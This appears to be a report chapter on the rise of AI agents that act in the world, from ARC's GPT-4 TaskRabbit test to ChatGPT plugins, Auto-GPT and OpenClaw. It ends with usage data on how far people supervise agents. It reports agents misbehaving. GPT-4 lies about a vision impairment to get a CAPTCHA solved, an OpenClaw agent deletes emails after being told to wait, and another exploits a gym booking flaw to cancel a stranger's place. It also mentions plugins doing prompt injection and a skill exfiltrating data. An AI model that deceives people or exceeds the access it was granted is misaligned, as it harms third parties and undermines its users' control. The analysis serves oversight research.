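2. 2Captcha's login page showed another CAPTCHA. The model proposed handing it to a copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it.
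3. The researcher deleted that idea and substituted a hint: "However my Tasker does know how to solve Captchas."
4. The agent sent the worker a screenshot and entered the worker's solution, but the site responded with a second puzzle.
5. The worker asked, jokingly, whether the customer was a robot. The model's written reasoning was that it should not reveal this and should invent an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment.
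6. The worker solved the second puzzle. The agent left a five-star review and a 10 per cent tip, but by the time it returned to 2Captcha the puzzle had expired. The researcher ended the run there to avoid troubling the worker further.

Press reports made the agent sound more independent than it was. Boing Boing's *gpt 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) listed steps in which GPT-4 went to TaskRabbit and messaged the worker. In the transcript, a researcher made every click and suggested going back to the worker. But the model produced the lie itself, and nobody prompted it at that point. The run is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could produce a suitable lie when a task called for one, but weak evidence that it could operate online by itself.

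ARC granted the access to find out what the model could do before the public had it. ARC Evals explained that it helped the agent past apparently trivial obstacles to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. Because a person carried out each step, the agent did not have real-world agency, but the worker was real and had not been told the truth. In later tests, ARC stopped helping agents that got stuck and altered an agent's behaviour only to get past the model's refusals. A human overseer watched those runs and could intervene.

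### ChatGPT plugins and the code interpreter

On 23 March 2023, nine days after GPT-4's release, OpenAI announced tools for ChatGPT called plugins. One reason given in OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) was that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT's launch and outside developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. OpenAI also wrote that a gradual release would let it study how people used plugins and what went wrong.

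The announcement covered four kinds of plugin, with different access and precautions:

| Plugin | Access granted | Reason given | Stated precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Search through Bing and read live pages | Find information newer than the training data | GET requests only, so no form submission; separation from OpenAI's other systems |
| Code interpreter | Write and run Python code; work with files that users upload | Do mathematics, analyse data and convert files | A sandbox with no internet access and limits on computing resources |
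| Retrieval | Search documents such as notes and emails | Answer from personal or company information | Access with permission; no effects outside the conversation |
| Third-party plugins | Send requests to services run by other companies | Book flights, order food and use other services | Gradual release; users choose which plugins to enable |

The third-party plugins worked much like the airline agent's tools, except that each outside company wrote the description of its own service. The first partners included the travel company Expedia, the grocery service Instacart and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable.

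OpenAI put its clearest technical limits on the tools it ran itself. It did not let the browser submit forms because such "transactional" operations carried greater safety and security risks, but a shopping or travel plugin could offer transactions. Plugins still allowed less than an unrestricted browser, since the model could use only the functions each plugin's maker had provided, though some provided many. Zapier, which links other companies' software, offered more than 50,000 actions across over 5,000 applications, according to the newsletter *What Did OpenAI Do This Week?* (2023). Some of these actions changed data.

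OpenAI's testers had found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent or spam emails, get around safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. The company responded by restricting risky behaviour, making it clearer to users when a plugin was operating, and releasing plugins first to a small number of paying subscribers and developers from a waiting list. It promised "safe, constrained actions" in response to a user's explicit request, but did not describe a separate approval step before each action.

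These precautions went well beyond those for WebGPT, but the plugins also gave the model much more access. Nakano and colleagues had wanted the burden of proof to rise with a model's capabilities. OpenAI tested plugins before releasing them, and it withheld internet access from the code interpreter despite making the tool less useful. But the announcement contained no measurements of how well the safeguards worked, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met that standard. The plugins also brought ChatGPT close to the line Hilton had drawn, although he was writing about training a model on tasks with real-world side effects, whereas OpenAI was adding plugins to a finished product.

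People did not necessarily use the most powerful plugins. In June 2023, Willison (2023) wrote that he used the browser and code interpreter every day but had found no third-party plugin worth keeping. He also cited a report that OpenAI's Sam Altman thought plugins had not yet found a market. He liked one explanation, that people who know what they want can often get it faster with a few clicks on the company's website. By 2026, AI companies ran live web search and code execution for their customers as standard services.

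## Auto-GPT and OpenClaw: agents assembled by independent developers

OpenAI decided what its own plugins could do, but it had less control over what other people built with its models. It sold access to them through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to a model and receive the output. Any programmer with an account could write a scaffold and connect it to whatever they liked. On 30 March 2023, a week after OpenAI announced plugins, the game designer Toran Bruce Richards released one such scaffold, Auto-GPT. It was open-source, so anyone could download and change the code. In November 2025, when the available models were far more capable, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version of OpenClaw, another open-source scaffold.

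### Auto-GPT's task loop

A user gave Auto-GPT a role and a short list of goals, and the program used GPT-4 to work out how to achieve them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On AutoGPT*, the model broke the goals into tasks, put them in order and carried out the first. It then assessed the result, added any new tasks and reordered the queue. A model can work from only a limited amount of text at a time, so the program also kept notes in an outside memory.

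If a user asked for a comparison of the five best-selling headphones, the model might list three tasks: find the products, collect their prices and write a table. If it then found that one product was no longer sold, it could add a task to find a replacement. Auto-GPT could search the web, read and write files, and run code on the user's computer. Other programmers soon built more tools for it, including a connection to a bitcoin wallet.

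By default, Auto-GPT displayed each command the model proposed and waited for the user to type "y". The user could also approve several commands in advance, or remove the approval step with a launch option called "continuous mode". The documentation advised against continuous mode because the agent might run forever or do things its user would not normally authorise. In the terms of Feng and colleagues, the user was an approver by default and an observer in continuous mode.

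Within weeks Auto-GPT was number one on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. The ranking reflected programmers' interest, but many of them may never have run the program. Building a similar agent was easy. Mowshowitz described a venture capitalist who had the idea for one and got GPT-4 to write the code.

### Why Auto-GPT mostly failed

Mowshowitz looked for things Auto-GPT had accomplished and found almost nothing. The agent got distracted, repeated itself in loops and left work half-finished, so someone had to supervise it. Some users said it was good at market research and faster than questioning GPT-4 or Bing directly. But most of the successes he found were tasks people could already do with those chatbots.

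Long chains of tasks are hard for an unreliable model. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of success and any failure ruins the result, a job with 20 steps succeeds only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, that rises to 82 per cent. Auto-GPT was supposed to notice and correct its errors, which would improve these odds, but it checked its work with the same model that had made the mistakes.

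One user gave a copy of the program, named ChaosGPT, the goals of causing mayhem, sowing distrust and destroying humanity. It searched the web for weapons and posted on Twitter, with no serious effect. The user had chosen these goals and granted the access on purpose, so the agent's goals had not gone wrong. Gwern's argument that only a few people need to be willing to build agents also applies here, because it took only one user to set this up.

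Mowshowitz nevertheless thought Auto-GPT was good news. He had concluded that people would turn language models into agents whatever anyone advised, and he feared an "agent overhang", in which they did so only after the models had become very capable. He thought that if people built weak agents first, the failures would be small and serve as warnings. Hilton and Christiano made a similar case for WebGPT, but Mowshowitz was defending experiments that no laboratory supervised.

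The writer Sarah Constantin saw less danger. She thought a dangerous agent would need to understand cause and effect and to keep its goals stable as its understanding of the world changed, and she expected neither ability in the 2020s. Mowshowitz replied that better models would learn about causes, and that years of tinkering by people across the internet could make goals stable enough. Agents can now finish many everyday tasks that Auto-GPT could not, which supports his view of the trend. But Constantin was writing about threats to human survival, and an agent that can sort email may still lack the properties she described.

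### What users gave OpenClaw

OpenClaw runs on a computer that the user owns or rents. The user connects it to an outside model, such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of the GPT models, and sends it requests through a messaging app. Steinberger changed the program's name several times, once after trademark complaints from Anthropic, and settled on OpenClaw on 30 January 2026.

Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that OpenClaw's website promised an assistant that "clears your inbox, sends emails, manages your calendar, checks you in for flights". An agent needs the user's logins to do all this, and according to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, OpenClaw needs access to all of a user's data and systems to work as a true personal assistant. Users could extend it with "skills",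 which are folders of instructions for particular jobs, many written by strangers. When Cisco's security researchers tested one of these skills, it sent data out of the computer without the user's knowledge.

An agent with access this broad can take actions its user never thought of. The student Jack Luo gave his agent such access and set it up to explore what it could do and to join websites for AI agents. He later discovered that, without being asked, it had created a profile for him on an experimental dating site and was screening possible matches.

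OpenClaw's default settings protected against outsiders better than against the agent's own actions. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on unless someone changes that setting, and that the documentation recommends an encrypted connection for remote use. But according to Verkkouutiset's Finnish news report *Metan johtaja liitti tekoälyagentin sähköpostiinsa*, OpenClaw does not require a person to approve the agent's actions. If that is correct, its default was less cautious than Auto-GPT's, even though it ran on stronger models.

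Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* pointed out that the program also stored passwords and API keys unencrypted, so any other program on the computer could read them. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, made OpenClaw easier to install, but the technology site The Register found that it still stored these secrets unencrypted and that users still had to turn on the sandbox themselves.

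The developers were open about the risks. Enterprise Security Tech quoted Steinberger as saying that "most non-techies should not install this." Another maintainer said the project was too dangerous for anyone who didn't know how to use a command line. Such warnings may deter some beginners, but they don't protect people who install the program anyway, whereas a default setting protects even users who never read the documentation.

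### How many people used it

No reliable count of OpenClaw's users exists. On 2 March 2026, it had 247,000 stars on GitHub, where users can "star" a project to bookmark it, and programmers had made 47,700 copies of its code there. As with Auto-GPT, these numbers mostly measure interest.

Security companies measured something closer to use by scanning the internet for OpenClaw's control page, which is supposed to be private. Censys, for example, searched for the page's title. Others, including Bitsight and SecurityScorecard, ran their own counts. Bitsight researcher João Cruz published his company's in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, and SecurityScorecard's first figures appeared in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. A post on longform.social compared later counts, and *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, repeated the largest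 one.

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Installations reachable from the internet |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight, as reported by Cruz | More than 30,000 |
| Early in the year | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214 and rising |
| February | SecurityScorecard, in longform.social | 135,000 |
| Late March | Live checks that *ASTELD* cites | About 500,000 |
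| 31 March | Censys, in longform.social | 63,070 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of about eight, although the counts were only days apart. The companies identified the software in different ways, and some methods probably included machines that others rejected. The smaller figure is more reliable because Censys confirmed what was running on each machine, while the larger figure is second-hand. Both figures leave out copies whose owners kept the default setting, because a scan can't find them, so the true number of users could be much higher than 63,070.

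A reachable control page may still keep intruders out by requiring a password. SecurityScorecard rated 63 per cent of the installations in its first count as vulnerable and linked 549 of them to earlier security breaches, though this doesn't prove that OpenClaw caused the breaches. *ASTELD* cites more than 15,000 installations that an outsider could have taken over through known flaws. It attributes the exposure to configuration errors, rented servers and deliberate choices by users. Anyone who took over one of these agents would have gained whatever access its owner had granted it.

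*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined complaints from users and programmers. The researchers went through more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 security reports on GitHub, and selected 162 posts and 180 reports for close study. They matched the problems to 59 types of flaw in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Many of these also occur in ordinary software, but they became more serious when combined with an agent's memory, logins and ability to act. The sample can't show how often OpenClaw failed, because the researchers selected it for security problems.

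OpenClaw's fame owed a lot to Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. By February it had 1.5 million registered agents, but the security company Wiz found that they belonged to only 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each. At first the site could not check whether an AI had written a post, and a Wired journalist posted there himself. Other reporters found that people had directed many of the most striking posts, including some that promoted those people's own products. Moltbook shows that many people let agents post in public, but its posts are poor evidence of what agents do when left alone. Meta bought the site in March.

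### The deleted emails

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw to her email. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, suggesting changes and waiting for her approval. She then asked it to also suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, and to do nothing until she told it to. It began removing emails without asking. She sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and shut the program down.

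Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that the real inbox was too large. A model's context window, the amount of text it can work from at once, has to hold the conversation and everything the agent reads. When the window fills up, the scaffold replaces older text with a summary, a step programmers call compaction. After compaction, the agent still had the task of cleaning up the inbox but not Yue's instruction to wait, which the summary had left out.

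Her approval rule, like the airline's, was only a sentence in the model's instructions. A scaffold that blocked every deletion until Yue pressed a button would have worked even after the model lost the instruction. Afterwards the agent saved the rule in a memory file that survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The rule is now harder to lose, but it is still only an instruction. Readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in "stop" command, which her messages, worded differently, may not have triggered.

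The agent's apology, which press coverage emphasized, doesn't show that the model had Yue's rule in its context while it was deleting emails. The agent wrote that it remembered the rule and had violated it, but Yue had just restated the rule in her question. Her explanation fits the way compaction works and is more plausible than deliberate disobedience.

The evidence for the incident is Yue's own account and her screenshots. According to the agent's message, it had deleted or archived hundreds of emails, not the "entire inbox" that the researcher Kate Crawford said it had deleted when she spoke at a technology conference in March. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success with the toy inbox had made her overconfident. Her test was sensible, but a small inbox could not reveal a problem that appears only when the context window fills up.

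### The gym waiting list

On 10 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported that another OpenClaw agent had removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class. Its user, whom the report calls Andrew, had asked it to book his morning classes. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, and The Indian Express give the sequence:

1. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and used it to book classes further ahead than the gym allowed.
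2. Andrew asked whether it could also move him up the waiting list for another class.
3. The agent discovered that the software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this on the person in first place, and the cancellation went through, moving Andrew from fourth to third.
4. Andrew told it to undo the change, but it could not put the other person back.
5. At his request, it wrote an email warning the software's maker about the flaw.

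The lost place was on a waiting list, according to Information Age and ASD (2026), a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency. Some later accounts say instead that the agent cancelled a confirmed booking.

Andrew had given the agent access to his own account, but the gym had not given him, or any program acting for him, control over other people's reservations. The agent therefore took control it had not been granted, even though the software didn't block it. Andrew had asked only whether moving up was possible, but the agent tried it. A permission prompt before the cancellation would have given him a chance to refuse, provided it made clear whose reservation would be cancelled.

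The story comes from one news report, based on Andrew's account and his exchanges with the agent. He works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers suspicious. ASD repeated ABC's report without confirming it independently. Neither Anthropic, whose Claude the agent used, nor the booking software's maker had responded when Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* appeared. The model is also uncertain, since Willison (2026) names it as Claude Opus 4.6, but Steinberger told Information Age that nobody had specified it. The account is technically plausible because missing permission checks are a common flaw, but it is weaker evidence than a published log would be.

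Experts disagreed about how significant such cases are. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that people should not treat every case as "rogue AI", and that AI companies benefit from publicity about how capable their systems are. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought similar incidents had become too common to dismiss as publicity. He called the gym case "a perfect example" of an AI doing what someone wants in a way they didn't want, and imagined an agent hacking an airline's database to get its user onto a full flight. Thickstun's suspicion of the companies applies less to the gym case, since Anthropic did not announce it, but Andrew's job raises a similar doubt.

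### Who refused access

China imposed the widest known restrictions on OpenClaw. In March 2026 the authorities moved to keep it off office computers at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing the risk of data leaks and unauthorised deletions. No reversal is known. The restrictions were not a national ban. Local governments in several technology centres announced support for businesses built around OpenClaw, and the Chinese companies Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it.

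In April, Anthropic changed its terms so that Claude subscribers could no longer connect outside scaffolds such as OpenClaw directly to their accounts. The Indian Express described this policy as still in effect after the gym incident. People could still use Claude with OpenClaw in other ways, and according to the newspaper, Andrew probably used an API key or Anthropic's own command-line program.

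Some large companies that were wary of OpenClaw, or competed with its developers, have moved towards agents like it. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February 2026, but by May Microsoft was internally testing a desktop product based on OpenClaw. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, and a new foundation took over the project. By September Meta was encouraging its staff to use an in-house agent that resembled OpenClaw, according to *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* (Pearl, 2026). Mint noted that Meta and OpenAI were also offering assistants that work around the clock, Muse and Dots, to the public.

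### What limited the harm in 2026

In 2023 the main safeguard against harm from Auto-GPT was its lack of ability. It could not reliably finish a market survey, so it was unlikely to finish anything dangerous, even when ChaosGPT's user asked it to. The models behind OpenClaw were good enough to find a flaw that the gym's programmers had missed, so any limit on harm had to come from something other than incompetence.

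Steinberger points to the models' training, telling Information Age that the latest models from the leading laboratories will usually reject behaviour like that of the gym agent. This is plausible, but models that usually reject such behaviour could still fail many times across tens of thousands of agents. OpenClaw's users also choose the model, so a user who finds one too cautious can switch to another.

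Checks in the systems that agents connect to are more dependable. If the gym's software had confirmed that each cancellation came from the person who held the place, the agent's request would have failed whatever the model produced. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio similarly argued that security can't depend "solely on whether an AI understands what is appropriate". But an OpenClaw user can send an agent to any website, and many owners of small websites have never tested their sites against a program that tries every possible request.

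Users could also limit the harm by restricting their agents. ASD advised people to use agents only for low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and review and approve what they do. OpenClaw attracted users by offering nearly the opposite. Yue could shut down her agent only because it ran on a computer in her home, and by then it had removed hundreds of emails.

Both incidents did little damage, mainly because little was at stake. One person lost a place in a queue for an exercise class, and another had to sort out her email. The same failures in a hospital's appointment system or a company's customer records could have done serious harm. Both cases became public because the users noticed and talked about them. Someone whose agent had leaked a password might never find out, so the known incidents probably understate the harm.

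## How often agents are allowed to act: usage records

The OpenClaw incidents became known because individual users talked about them, so they can't show how often people let agents act. Downloads, logs of tool calls and surveys come closer to measuring that, though each covers only some agents. Stein tracked the tools people install for their agents, Anthropic examined what agents running on Claude did, and builders and companies answered two surveys about the agents they use.

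### The shift towards action tools

Stein searched for public MCP servers on GitHub and on Smithery, a directory of such servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Stein used a Claude model to help remove the many that were documentation or unrelated code, and also dropped servers that nobody had starred or that did not clearly list their tools. That left 19,388 servers, with 177,436 tools, from November 2024, when the protocol was released, through February 2026.

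The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then labelled every tool as a perception, reasoning or action tool. To check the labels, 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time. The labels are accurate enough to detect a large change, but not a difference of a few percentage points.

To estimate which tools people use, Stein collected monthly download figures from npm and PyPI, the main sites where programmers get JavaScript and Python packages. Action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads over the period. Among servers published by registered companies, such as PayPal and Stripe, the share rose from 21 to 71 per cent. These companies made about 5 per cent of the tools, but their tools accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads, so hobbyists can't explain the trend.

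The result depends heavily on whether one counts tools or downloads:

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose, of any type | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Tools that can change something are a minority of the tools developers publish but a majority of those people install. The starting figure of 27 per cent, however, describes a very small group of early adopters. Even in January 2025, people downloaded the tools only about 80,000 times, compared with 14 million times in February 2026.

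### Why a download is not an action

Each download installs a server with all its tools, and Stein counts it as one use of each tool. Six of the 13 booking tools in *τ-bench* write to the database. If an airline published those 13 tools as an MCP server, each download would count as 46 per cent action, even if the agent only ever searched for flights. The 65 per cent is therefore a share of the tools people install, and the share of agents' calls that change something could be much higher or lower.

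The number of installations also depends on how people set up their agents. A programmer who adds a server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine adds a download each time. Someone who switches on a ready-made connector in a chatbot adds none, and neither does a company that keeps its own copy of the package. Stein warns that the records may mostly show which tools developers are trying out rather than the ones in routine use.

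Download figures were available for only 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total, and are skewed towards programmers. Servers for software and other IT work received 90 per cent of the downloads. In Smithery's records of actual uses for part of 2025, which include servers that run remotely, software and other IT work accounted for 80 per cent of uses.

Stein could study only tools that developers had published, so the data include no private ones. A bank that connects an agent to its payment system has good reasons to keep that code private, and it may not use MCP at all. Programming agents also come with built-in tools for editing files and running commands, which need no separate server. Stein therefore treats the results as a lower bound on the actions available to agents. The omission could bias the action share in either direction, because companies might give their private agents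 more power than public tools offer or restrict them to reading.

### Browsers and payments

Much of the growth in action tools came from tools that control a web browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. General-purpose tools like these rose from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads. This increase is less certain than the rise in action tools, because human reviewers agreed with the model's labels for generality only 72 per cent of the time.

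Of the downloads of general-purpose servers, 94 per cent were for servers that let an agent act, whereas 95 per cent of perception tool downloads were limited to a narrow setting, such as one company's data. People who let an agent act have therefore often used the tools that are hardest to restrict. A company can set a spending limit on a payment tool, but an agent with a browser and a saved credit card can buy things on any site that accepts the card.

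Stein examined payments separately, as part of a trial project with British financial authorities. The number of public servers with at least one payment tool rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In an earlier summary, with data ending a month sooner, Stein's institute, AISI, reported more than 1,200 and noted a concentration in cryptocurrency, where transactions may be irreversible.

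Payment servers multiplied by about 34 over those 13 months, while the total number of public MCP tools multiplied by 36. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it gives no sign that developers were turning to payments faster than to anything else. By the end of the period, about 8 per cent of all MCP servers could make some kind of payment. That figure covers the servers available, not how often agents used them to pay, and an agent's owner might install one only to check a balance. It also leaves out purchases that agents make through a browser.

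Most action tools supported medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. Finance was an exception, with more tools than its high stakes would predict. In medicine, tools typically handled less serious parts of a job, such as processing images, rather than authorising prescriptions. These findings need caution because a tool's stakes rating comes from the occupation it supports. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) notes that Stein focused on broad areas of work because the finer occupational labels are less reliable.

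### A million tool calls

Anthropic could observe something closer to behaviour, because agents built on Claude send their tool requests through its API. For the study published in February 2026, it took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers. Claude read each call along with the conversation and the customer's instructions, then judged how it was supervised and what it could affect. Anthropic reported three main figures:

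- 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

In this sample, 0.8 per cent is about 8,000 calls. About 200,000 calls came from agents with no visible safeguard, and about 270,000 had no visible human involvement. Agents therefore acted without apparent supervision on a large scale, although most of their actions could be undone.

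Anthropic studied its own customers and used its own model, Claude, to classify their conversations. Privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading the conversations, so they tested Claude's labels on internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it concluded that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. This could happen when a human's message appeared only because the agent was moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work where Anthropic can't see it.

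Being "involved in some way" is also a much weaker condition than approving an action. A traveller chatting with an airline's agent counts as involved even if the agent books a seat before the traveller agrees. The safeguard figure has a similar weakness, because Claude could read an instruction telling an agent to ask first but could not see whether the customer's scaffold would block an agent that failed to ask.

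Some of the calls may not have affected anything. Anthropic could not separate real use from tests, and it believes that many of the riskiest calls were tests. The group of calls with the highest published risk score, 6.0 out of 10, involved planting hidden code to steal API keys. Agents were also trading cryptocurrency with little human direction, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades went through. The method can also miss real dangers. Anthropic's privacy software leaves out any group of similar actions that comes from only a few customers, so a hazardous use by a single company would not appear on the list.

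The averages also combine easy and difficult work, and people were least involved in the most complex tasks, where an agent has the most decisions to make. They were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but only 67 per cent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a job has many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom.

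### Why the percentages cannot be multiplied

About 0.22 per cent of calls, or 2,200 in the sample, may have been irreversible actions with no apparent human involvement. This estimate comes from multiplying 0.8 per cent, the share of calls that were irreversible, by 27 per cent, the share with no apparent human involvement. It holds only if irreversible actions were as likely as other calls to have no apparent human involvement.

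That calculation works only if irreversible calls are as likely as other calls to happen without a person involved, and there is no reason to expect this. An airline might let its agent search for flights freely but require staff to approve every refund. If most of Anthropic's customers worked that way, the true number would be far below 2,200 and could be close to zero. Another company might have an agent send thousands of routine emails overnight. If such companies made most of the irreversible calls, nearly all 8,000 could have happened without a person involved.

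The two published percentages are consistent with anywhere from zero to about 8,000 calls being both irreversible and unsupervised. To narrow the range, Anthropic would have to count the calls that Claude gave both labels. Errors in either label would still affect that count. A 1 per cent error rate in detecting irreversible actions would produce 10,000 mistakes across a million calls, more than the number of irreversible calls reported.

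### How people supervise Claude Code

The other half of Anthropic's study covered Claude Code, where the company can follow whole sessions. By default, users approve each action, so their use of auto-approve shows how often they give up that control. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

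Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as growing trust, but adds that some people may be adjusting the product to suit themselves. Another explanation is that the most experienced users were unusual from the beginning. Anthropic published the figures on 18 February 2026, and they cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day, including weekends. People who use a programming agent that heavily may have disliked permission prompts from their first week. Separating the two explanations would require following the same users over time.

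*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely they watch an agent depends on time and fatigue as well as on how risky the task feels and how much they trust the agent. So someone may turn on auto-approve because they trust the agent or because they are tired of approving its actions.

Experienced users interrupted Claude more often, however. People with about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9 per cent. A turn is the period from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This makes sense, because a user who approves every action can refuse at the prompt and has little need to interrupt.

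Users' reasons for interrupting weaken the evidence for active oversight. In 32 per cent of cases the user was supplying missing technical information or a correction, and in 17 per cent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Much of this is ordinary collaboration, and a user who interrupts to speed up the work isn't necessarily watching for harm. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures for auto-approve and interruptions both describe users grouped by experience, so they can't show that the people who turned off approvals were the ones watching closely.

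Claude also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In 35 per cent of these pauses it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. Such pauses can prevent mistakes that the user isn't watching for, but they depend on the model recognising its uncertainty. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

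### The longest turns

Claude Code usually works alone only briefly. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. Anthropic found a trend only among the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the decline may reflect a changing mix of users, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, or a return from hobby projects to more limited tasks at work.

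The growth was steady across Anthropic's releases of new models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users were gradually trusting the agent with more, and argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The gap between that estimate and Anthropic's own figure is weak evidence for this, as Anthropic partly concedes, because METR measures the time a person would need and Anthropic measures the time Claude ran. A model that finishes five hours of human work in 20 minutes would appear in Anthropic's records as a 20-minute turn.

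Data from Anthropic's staff support the argument better. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But these users worked for the company that built the tool, and they could test the software they were working on before using it.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and uses the study to argue that regulators should not require human approval of every action. This interest gives little reason to doubt the raw figures, because turn lengths are timed directly in the product. It matters more for the company's interpretation, especially the claim that experienced users still supervise their agents effectively.

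### What one prompt sets off

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude took an average of about 10 actions per user message, such as reading a file, changing code or running a command, and sometimes took more than 100. A typical session had about four such exchanges.

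For the same study, a model also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Each message from a user whom the model rated a novice at the task set off about five actions, compared with about 12 for an expert. In Anthropic's earlier figures, which grouped people by how long they had used the product, the more experienced group also let the agent do more.

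The number of actions per message measures how much work people delegate, not how closely they check it. When an agent takes ten actions after one message, the user may have answered a permission prompt before each one.

Fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent of sessions over the seven months, while operating software, which includes deploying programs and configuring systems, grew from 14 to 21 per cent. This shift may make agents' mistakes more serious, because a programmer can usually discard a bad edit before anyone else sees it, but a bad change to a running service can affect its customers immediately.

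The study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with Claude. Anthropic says that the non-interactive use it left out is a substantial share of activity and that finding a way to measure it is a priority. Non-interactive use would include jobs that another program starts with no person present, so the best records of how people supervise Claude Code leave out the sessions in which supervision is likely to be weakest.

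### How far builders let agents run

Most business agents are not programming assistants, and many run on other companies' models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of people who build these agents and on interviews with 20 teams. The survey received 306 responses between July and October 2025, of which 86 concerned systems in pilot or full use.

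Of the systems in use, 68 per cent carried out at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent carried out fewer than five. Only 60 of a possible 86 respondents answered this question, so the 68 per cent represents about 41 systems. If the other 26 had answered, the figure could have been anywhere from 48 to 78 per cent. The researchers recruited largely through AI events, an online course and their own professional networks, and they caution against reading their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

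Pan and colleagues found that prototypes and research agents were more likely than agents already in use to run for tens of steps or to have no explicit step limit. Builders seem to allow a lot of autonomy while they explore what an agent can do, then restrict it before real users depend on it.

Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 restricted their agents by setting out the sequence of tasks in advance. One system for insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Under Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents, this is closer to a workflow, although the model has some freedom within each stage. Only one team let its agent explore without constraints, and it did so in a sandbox.

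Six teams gave their systems read-only access. One of these systems investigates failures in computer services, writes a report and proposes a plan, which engineers then carry out. The system is very close to Karnofsky's tool AI, even though its builders call it an agent. It has no real-world agency, but a count of "agents in production" would still include it.

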